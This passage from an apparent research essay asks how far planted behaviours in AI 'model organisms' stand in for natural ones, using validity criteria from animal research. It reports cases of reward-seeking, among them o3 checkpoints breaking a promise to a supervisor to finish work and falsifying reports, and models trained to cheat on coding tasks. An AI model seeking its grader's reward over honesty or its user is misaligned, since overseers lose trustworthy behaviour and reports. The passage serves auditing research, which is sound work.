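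- Construct validity means that the causes of the animal's condition, or the changes in its brain, correspond to those behind the human illness.
- Predictive validity means that the animal's response to a treatment predicts the patients' response.

A language model organism has face validity almost automatically, because builders train it to show the behaviour. That is little evidence that the behaviour has the same cause in ordinary models. *Is it possible to overcome issues of external validity*, a review of animal research, gives the example of a mouse with an altered SOD1 gene. The mouse shows some characteristics of motor neurone disease, but that doesn't guarantee that the same mechanism produces them in humans.

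Predictive validity is the most relevant criterion for auditing research, where auditing tools take the place of drugs. *Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder* explains that Willner required an animal model to respond to all effective drugs, including those of different types, and to no ineffective ones. A drug's potency in the animal also had to correlate with its potency in patients. A set of planted models would meet the equivalent standard if each tool's success on them matched its success on natural cases.

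There is already some evidence of false positives. The activation-reading tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested had worked on planted behaviours but did not help with natural ones. The tasks also differed, though, so the tools may have failed partly because the question about natural behaviours was harder.

*Evaluating the Validity of Model Organisms*, a review for biologists, points out problems with all three criteria. Researchers can confirm predictive validity only once they know what works in patients. Construct validity has several meanings, and face validity is hard to apply when rodents in depression tests do things that depressed people don't. Biologists accept those tests mainly because existing antidepressants reverse the behaviour.

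Auditing research could repeat that last mistake. If builders discard organisms as failures whenever familiar tools don't work on them, their benchmark will favour new tools that resemble the old ones. Biology has no agreed standard for judging animal models that they could copy. *Logical fallacies in animal model research* notes that the criteria vary from study to study, and that one proposal expands Willner's three criteria to nine.

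### What takes the place of shared ancestry

Biologists also rely on animals that nobody bred to be ill. Levy and Currie, in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, argue that an animal such as the fruit fly serves as a specimen of a larger class. Biologists often have evidence that the fly represents the class, and they rely on it when they extend a finding from the fly to other species. Builders of language models lack such evidence.

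Some of that evidence is circumstantial. Hodgkin and Huxley studied the giant nerve fibre of a squid and worked out how nerve impulses travel. They suggested that the same mechanism might operate in other animals, because changing sodium and potassium levels had similar effects on nerve and muscle from many species.

The other kind of evidence is shared ancestry. Nobody can easily measure the metabolism of a colossal squid, which lives in the deep sea, but biologists have measured it in smaller members of the same family. They used those measurements to estimate how little food the colossal squid needs, and concluded that it probably waits for prey instead of chasing it. If several relatives share a trait, they probably inherited it from a common ancestor, and another descendant probably inherited it too. This inference works best for basic traits, which evolution seldom changes.

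Levy and Currie contrast specimens with theoretical models, such as Vito Volterra's equations explaining why predatory fish did well when fishing stopped during the First World War. Volterra chose what went into his equations, so they were not a sample of anything. He justified applying them to the Adriatic by pointing to features they shared with real fisheries, above all that predators multiply when prey are plentiful and prey decline when predators are plentiful. Levy and Currie add that a living organism can also serve as a theoretical model, as when a biologist bred flour beetles to study selection between groups rather than to learn about beetles in particular.

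In *What's so special about model organisms?*, Ankeny and Leonelli (2011) see less of a contrast. They treat model organisms as representations, and separate the phenomenon an organism represents (its target) from the other organisms the findings should apply to (its scope). For example, researchers might use a frog to study respiration (the target) in all mammals (the scope). Ankeny and Leonelli admit that claims about scope often rest on "a sort of promissory note", because the evidence for them usually comes from outside the project. The airline models have a clear target, but their scope could be all chatbots or only chatbots fine-tuned on conversations about travel.

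The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports doubts about whether artificial neural networks can serve as model organisms, since they share no evolutionary history with the animals or people they are supposed to represent. The objection is weaker when one language model represents another. Two models fine-tuned from Llama 3.3 70B started from the same weights, and models from different companies have similar architectures and learned from much of the same web text.

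This common origin supports conclusions about what the models acquired before they diverged. It helps explain why the features behind emergent misalignment appeared in several model families, all of which were pretrained on text about villains. But builders add the planted property after the models diverge. Biologists call a shared trait homologous if two species inherited it from a common ancestor and homoplastic if it evolved separately in each. An airline preference planted by fine-tuning and one acquired from travel blogs are homoplastic, so the models' common origin gives no reason to expect the two preferences to work the same way.

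Under Levy and Currie's distinction, a model organism is therefore a specimen with respect to what it inherited from pretraining and a theoretical model with respect to what the researchers planted. Conclusions about the planted part need a direct comparison with the natural case, such as Volterra's comparison of his model with real fisheries.

Descent can also be a poor guide to what a model has inherited. Levy and Currie mention that bacteria pass genes to one another directly, which makes their lineages hard to trace. Something similar happens when developers train language models on one another's outputs. DeepSeek-R1, for example, often gives false answers on subjects politically sensitive in China. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) report that a version of Llama trained on R1's outputs does this much less,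 and they suspect the reason is that the underlying Llama is uncensored.

### The extrapolator's circle

Comparing the planted property directly with the natural one leads to a problem philosophers call the extrapolator's circle. To show that a mechanism in mice is similar enough to the one in humans, researchers have to know how the human mechanism works, and if they already know that, they may not have needed to study mice. Similarly, anyone who could show that the ten airline models work like the commercial chatbot would already understand the chatbot's preference.

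*Models and mechanisms* requires a solution to justify extrapolation even when the model and its target differ in ways that matter, and to work with only limited knowledge of the target. It proposes comparative process tracing, in which researchers work out the mechanism in the model and then compare it with the target at the stages where a difference is most likely. This lets them leave many of the other stages unexamined.

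Philosophers disagree about how far knowledge of mechanisms helps with extrapolation. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology*, which draws on the development of statins, concludes that extrapolation is more reliable the more directly researchers establish that the mechanisms are similar. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* argues that, apart from a few cases, serious obstacles prevent knowledge of mechanisms from being a robust solution. The second view seems to fit language models better at present, because researchers seldom understand the whole mechanism even in a model they built.

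*Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, by Trott, treats many problems in research on language models as questions about the limits of extrapolation. Researchers can run thousands of experiments on a target language model, which they can't do on a patient. They usually have plenty of access to the commercial chatbot and lack only the correct answers to check their results against. They can therefore try to avoid the circle by comparing how planted and natural properties behave across many tests, by planting something other than the property they want to measure, or by finding a natural case with a known answer.

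### Is a planted preference the same thing as a native one?

Psychologists have a body of theory for comparing properties that nobody can observe directly. It concerns validity, which in this field means whether a test score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply it to machine learning and summarise the reasoning as

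M(F) ∧ A → I

Here M(F) is the set of scores the models F received, A is a set of further assumptions, and I is the conclusion. The scores alone support very little. The recommended approach is to state the conclusion, list the assumptions it needs, collect evidence for and against each, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

The most modest conclusion from an auditing benchmark is that the tools would do about as well on new models of the same kind. This follows if the benchmark's models are independent of the tools, come at random from one population, and are numerous enough. AuditBench's 14 behaviours are not a random sample, but if we treat them as one, a good score might generalise to other models built by the same recipes. It can't generalise in this statistical sense to models whose behaviours arose naturally, because no such model could have been drawn for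 the sample.

Going further requires an account of what the score measures. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three such accounts, which lead to different conclusions about a planted preference.

Borsboom's causal account requires the property to exist and to cause the differences in scores. It suits planted preferences well, because removing the adapter removes the preference, and increasing the adapter's strength usually makes the behaviour stronger. A native preference has no adapter to remove or adjust. Freiesleben doubts that anyone can yet show that complex properties such as reasoning exist in this sense inside a language model.

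Messick and Kane treat validity as belonging to a particular interpretation or use of a score. On this account, Macbeth's planted condo preferences are good enough to test whether a tool can recover decision weights, but a conclusion about a chatbot's preferences would need further evidence. Freiesleben objects that the account does little to help researchers decide what the property is.

He prefers Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 account, in which a property gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, a web of predicted relations to other properties and to observable results. His example is a theory of human abilities in which reasoning is observed in narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, and correlates with other abilities, such as working memory. A test with only one kind of task covers too little of the property, so he wants researchers to set out the network before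 they write the benchmark.

Freiesleben writes about abilities, but the approach can be extended to preferences. For the airline, the network might predict that a model with the preference:

- picks the airline however somebody words the question, but gives it up for a large enough saving;
- describes its preference accurately;
- puts the airline into itineraries without a request to compare airlines;
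- judges news about the airline more favourably than the same news about a competitor.

A model trained only on choices between flights might pass the tests on choices and still judge the news neutrally. If models with a native preference tend to judge that news favourably, the planted preference is narrower than the native one, even though both go by the same name. Researchers could run all these tests on both kinds of model and compare the patterns of results. Freiesleben notes that it is far easier to give many tests to one language model than to one group of people.

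The existing evidence covers only small parts of such a network. Training GPT-4o to report planted preferences accurately also improved its reports of preferences nobody had planted, which suggests that planted and native preferences are related in some way. But ordinary models may have few stable attitudes for planted ones to match. When Buchanan and Foster reworded their investment question, an ordinary Llama model's estimated risk aversion fell almost to zero. If native attitudes change that much with the wording, a planted attitude that stays constant would be unlike them.

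Borsboom's account would require the two preferences to have the same cause, which a matching pattern would not prove. Freiesleben also concedes that a network borrowed from human psychology may not fit language models. But the approach avoids some of the circularity, because researchers can observe how a native preference relates to other behaviour without knowing what produces it.

### Planting a belief to measure a native disposition

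Researchers can study a model's preference without planting it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) planted beliefs about what other parties want, then measured whom the model chose to please. They were studying reward-seeking, which they define as how strongly a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers in reinforcement learning.

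Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model that tries to please its grader and one that tries to help its user act alike whenever the grader rewards helpful answers. The difference should appear only if the model believes the grader and user want different things. Stating what each wants in the prompt might not work, since the model could disbelieve it or recognise a test. The team therefore used synthetic document training to instil these beliefs, with texts that described what each party wanted but never showed an AI acting on that information.

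An early version planted one party's wishes at a time and failed on models with a known loyalty. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python. The model inferred that the leadership must want the law obeyed and started writing comprehensions, which made it look loyal to the EU.

The final design puts two parties in conflict. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants a feature f, such as comprehensions, and that the user wants the alternative, ordinary for-loops. A second copy learns the reverse. The measure is

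gap = R(grader wants f, user wants not-f) − R(grader wants not-f, user wants f)

where R is the share of the copy's programs that contain f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. If the documents merely made comprehensions more prominent in the model's mind, so to speak, both copies should write more of them and the effect should largely cancel. For most results, the team compared log-odds instead of plain shares, because a share near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

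To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues built three ordinary model organisms from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They trained one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. But on the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please the user slightly favoured the grader when the user and grader conflicted.

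The team attributes this miss to the organism. The starting model already favoured the grader, and training moved it only part of the way towards the user. That is plausible, but the method might also be biased towards the grader, for instance if the documents about graders are more convincing. Such a bias would distort the result for a single model much more than a comparison between two models given the same documents.

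The main results are comparisons of that kind. The team tested four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, which had no safety training, and fine-tuned 36 copies of each. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour rose during the run, while the gaps between other pairs of parties changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping promises, but results were mixed on two of the other main sets.

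For the promise task, the team planted beliefs about honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its work. In the planted beliefs, either the grader wanted the work finished at all costs and the leadership wanted honesty, or the other way round.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
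|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In log-odds, the gap is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at nearly the same rate before it read any documents, so the large gap comes mostly from the copy that believed honesty would be rewarded and became much more honest. A second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar change between the two checkpoints.

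The method also passed a test on two organisms that the team had not made. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had used reinforcement learning to produce these models, which cheat on coding tasks. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. This difference matched Redwood's earlier impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more deeply.

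This design doesn't require assuming that a planted disposition resembles a native one, because the disposition comes from the model's own training. The remaining assumption is that the copies still have the original's disposition after being trained on the documents. This is easier to accept, because the copies differ from the original only in that last stage of training.

The assumption could still fail. Document training can change what a model treats as real. The team left out two safeguards that others use to keep implanted facts from becoming too prominent, and it did not broadly compare the copies with the original on unrelated prompts. It also had to revise the documents many times to get reliable results, so a gap of zero on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents didn't work. The evidence that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking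 comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks.

### Natural cases with a known answer

For a few natural properties, researchers can find the correct answers outside the model. Developers in China train their models not to discuss certain political subjects accurately, and anyone can look up what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989. Casademunt and colleagues used these models to test methods for getting a model to tell the truth and for detecting when it doesn't.

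The researchers wrote questions on 12 subjects, chose the ones that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, and kept 90 for the final test. GPT-4.1-mini supplied more than 1,500 facts for the answers, and a second model checked them. The censored models sometimes answered correctly, so they evidently contained at least some of the information that their answers usually left out or denied.

Several methods increased the number of true facts in the answers. Fine-tuning on examples of honesty unrelated to China had the largest effect. Over ten attempts at each question, it raised the share of facts that a small Qwen3 model revealed from 26% to 73%. Two simple prompting methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. No method removed all the false answers.

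Other results differed from those on planted models. One black-box technique that had done well at revealing planted secrets made both Qwen3 models less honest than simply asking them. Sparse autoencoders had helped auditors discover a planted aim, but the team found little sign that they revealed anything beyond what was visible in the text. The team made this test strict by removing words connected with China from the feature descriptions, so that the tool couldn't merely search for the subject.

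Detecting false answers was easier. When the larger Qwen3 model judged its own answers as if another model had written them, it did nearly as well as the uncensored GPT-4.1-mini. The team also trained linear probes on unrelated statements, showing each one once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate. These probes did somewhat worse than self-judgement on the larger model, but about as well on the smaller one. Predictive validity would require a result like this, because researchers had previously tested probes on models they had instructed to lie.

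These comparisons are indirect. Casademunt and colleagues did not run the same methods on both planted and censored models, so the studies also differ in their starting models, questions and grading. A stricter test would plant a secret of similar importance in the same Qwen3 model and apply every method to both. It would also help to know how the censorship arose, but the developers have not published a recipe that builders could copy.

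Censorship is also only partly natural, because developers trained it into the models on purpose, though not for an experiment. That makes it more like a model organism's planted property than an accidental bias would be. Some methods may have worked because the censorship was shallow. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat data also made the models more truthful, perhaps by undoing some of the earlier training. An accidental bias learned throughout pretraining might be harder to undo.

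The choice of test questions also matters. The team preferred questions that produced a mixture of true and false answers over ones that the models always refused, and expects that a different method would have performed best if it had chosen the refused questions. Even a natural case therefore gives a ranking of methods for only one sort of question, and researchers would need several such cases before trusting the ranking elsewhere.

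### When independently built models agree

Natural cases with a known answer are rare, and none exist for properties that people fear in future systems. To study those properties, builders can follow Ward's suggestion in *Three types of model organism* and look for tendencies that independently built models share. Such tendencies probably come from the property rather than from any one recipe. Pharmacologists use a similar strategy, which *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* calls robustness reasoning.

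How strongly agreement between recipes counts as evidence depends on whether the recipes are independent. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that favouring the airline leads a model to recommend the airline's credit card. If it does, every recipe will produce a model that recommends the card. If it doesn't, each recipe has a 30% chance of producing such a model by accident. The chance that five independent recipes all do so by accident is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, so seeing all five agree would raise our confidence from 50% to 99.8%.

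Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that something the recipes have in common produces the recommendations. With s for that chance, e for the chance of a separate accident and k for the number of recipes, the chance of misleading agreement is

s + (1 − s)eᵏ = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0024 ≈ 0.102

Five recipes then raise our confidence to only 90.7%, and adding more recipes that share the same feature could not raise it above 90.9%.

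Builders of model organisms often start from the same few open models and train them with LoRA on text from a small number of commercial models. Those commercial models may all portray a biased or scheming AI as talking in the same way, and this stereotype would then appear in every organism trained on their text, even when different teams built them.

Emergent misalignment shows how agreement between recipes can mislead. Many recipes produced it, but they all used answers that were wrong on purpose, so their agreement did not show that training on wrong answers of any kind has this effect. Training on mistakes that people had really made hardly ever produced it in models that remained coherent. This more natural data showed that it might matter whether the answers were wrong on purpose.

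Adding recipes therefore helps most when each new one lacks something the others share. For the airline preference, one team could use conversations written by people, another could reward recommendations of the airline in reinforcement learning, and a third could add travel blogs during pretraining. If the credit card appeared in all their models, the text of the original conversations could no longer explain it. If it appeared only in models trained on those conversations, the researchers would have good reason not to expect it from the commercial chatbot.
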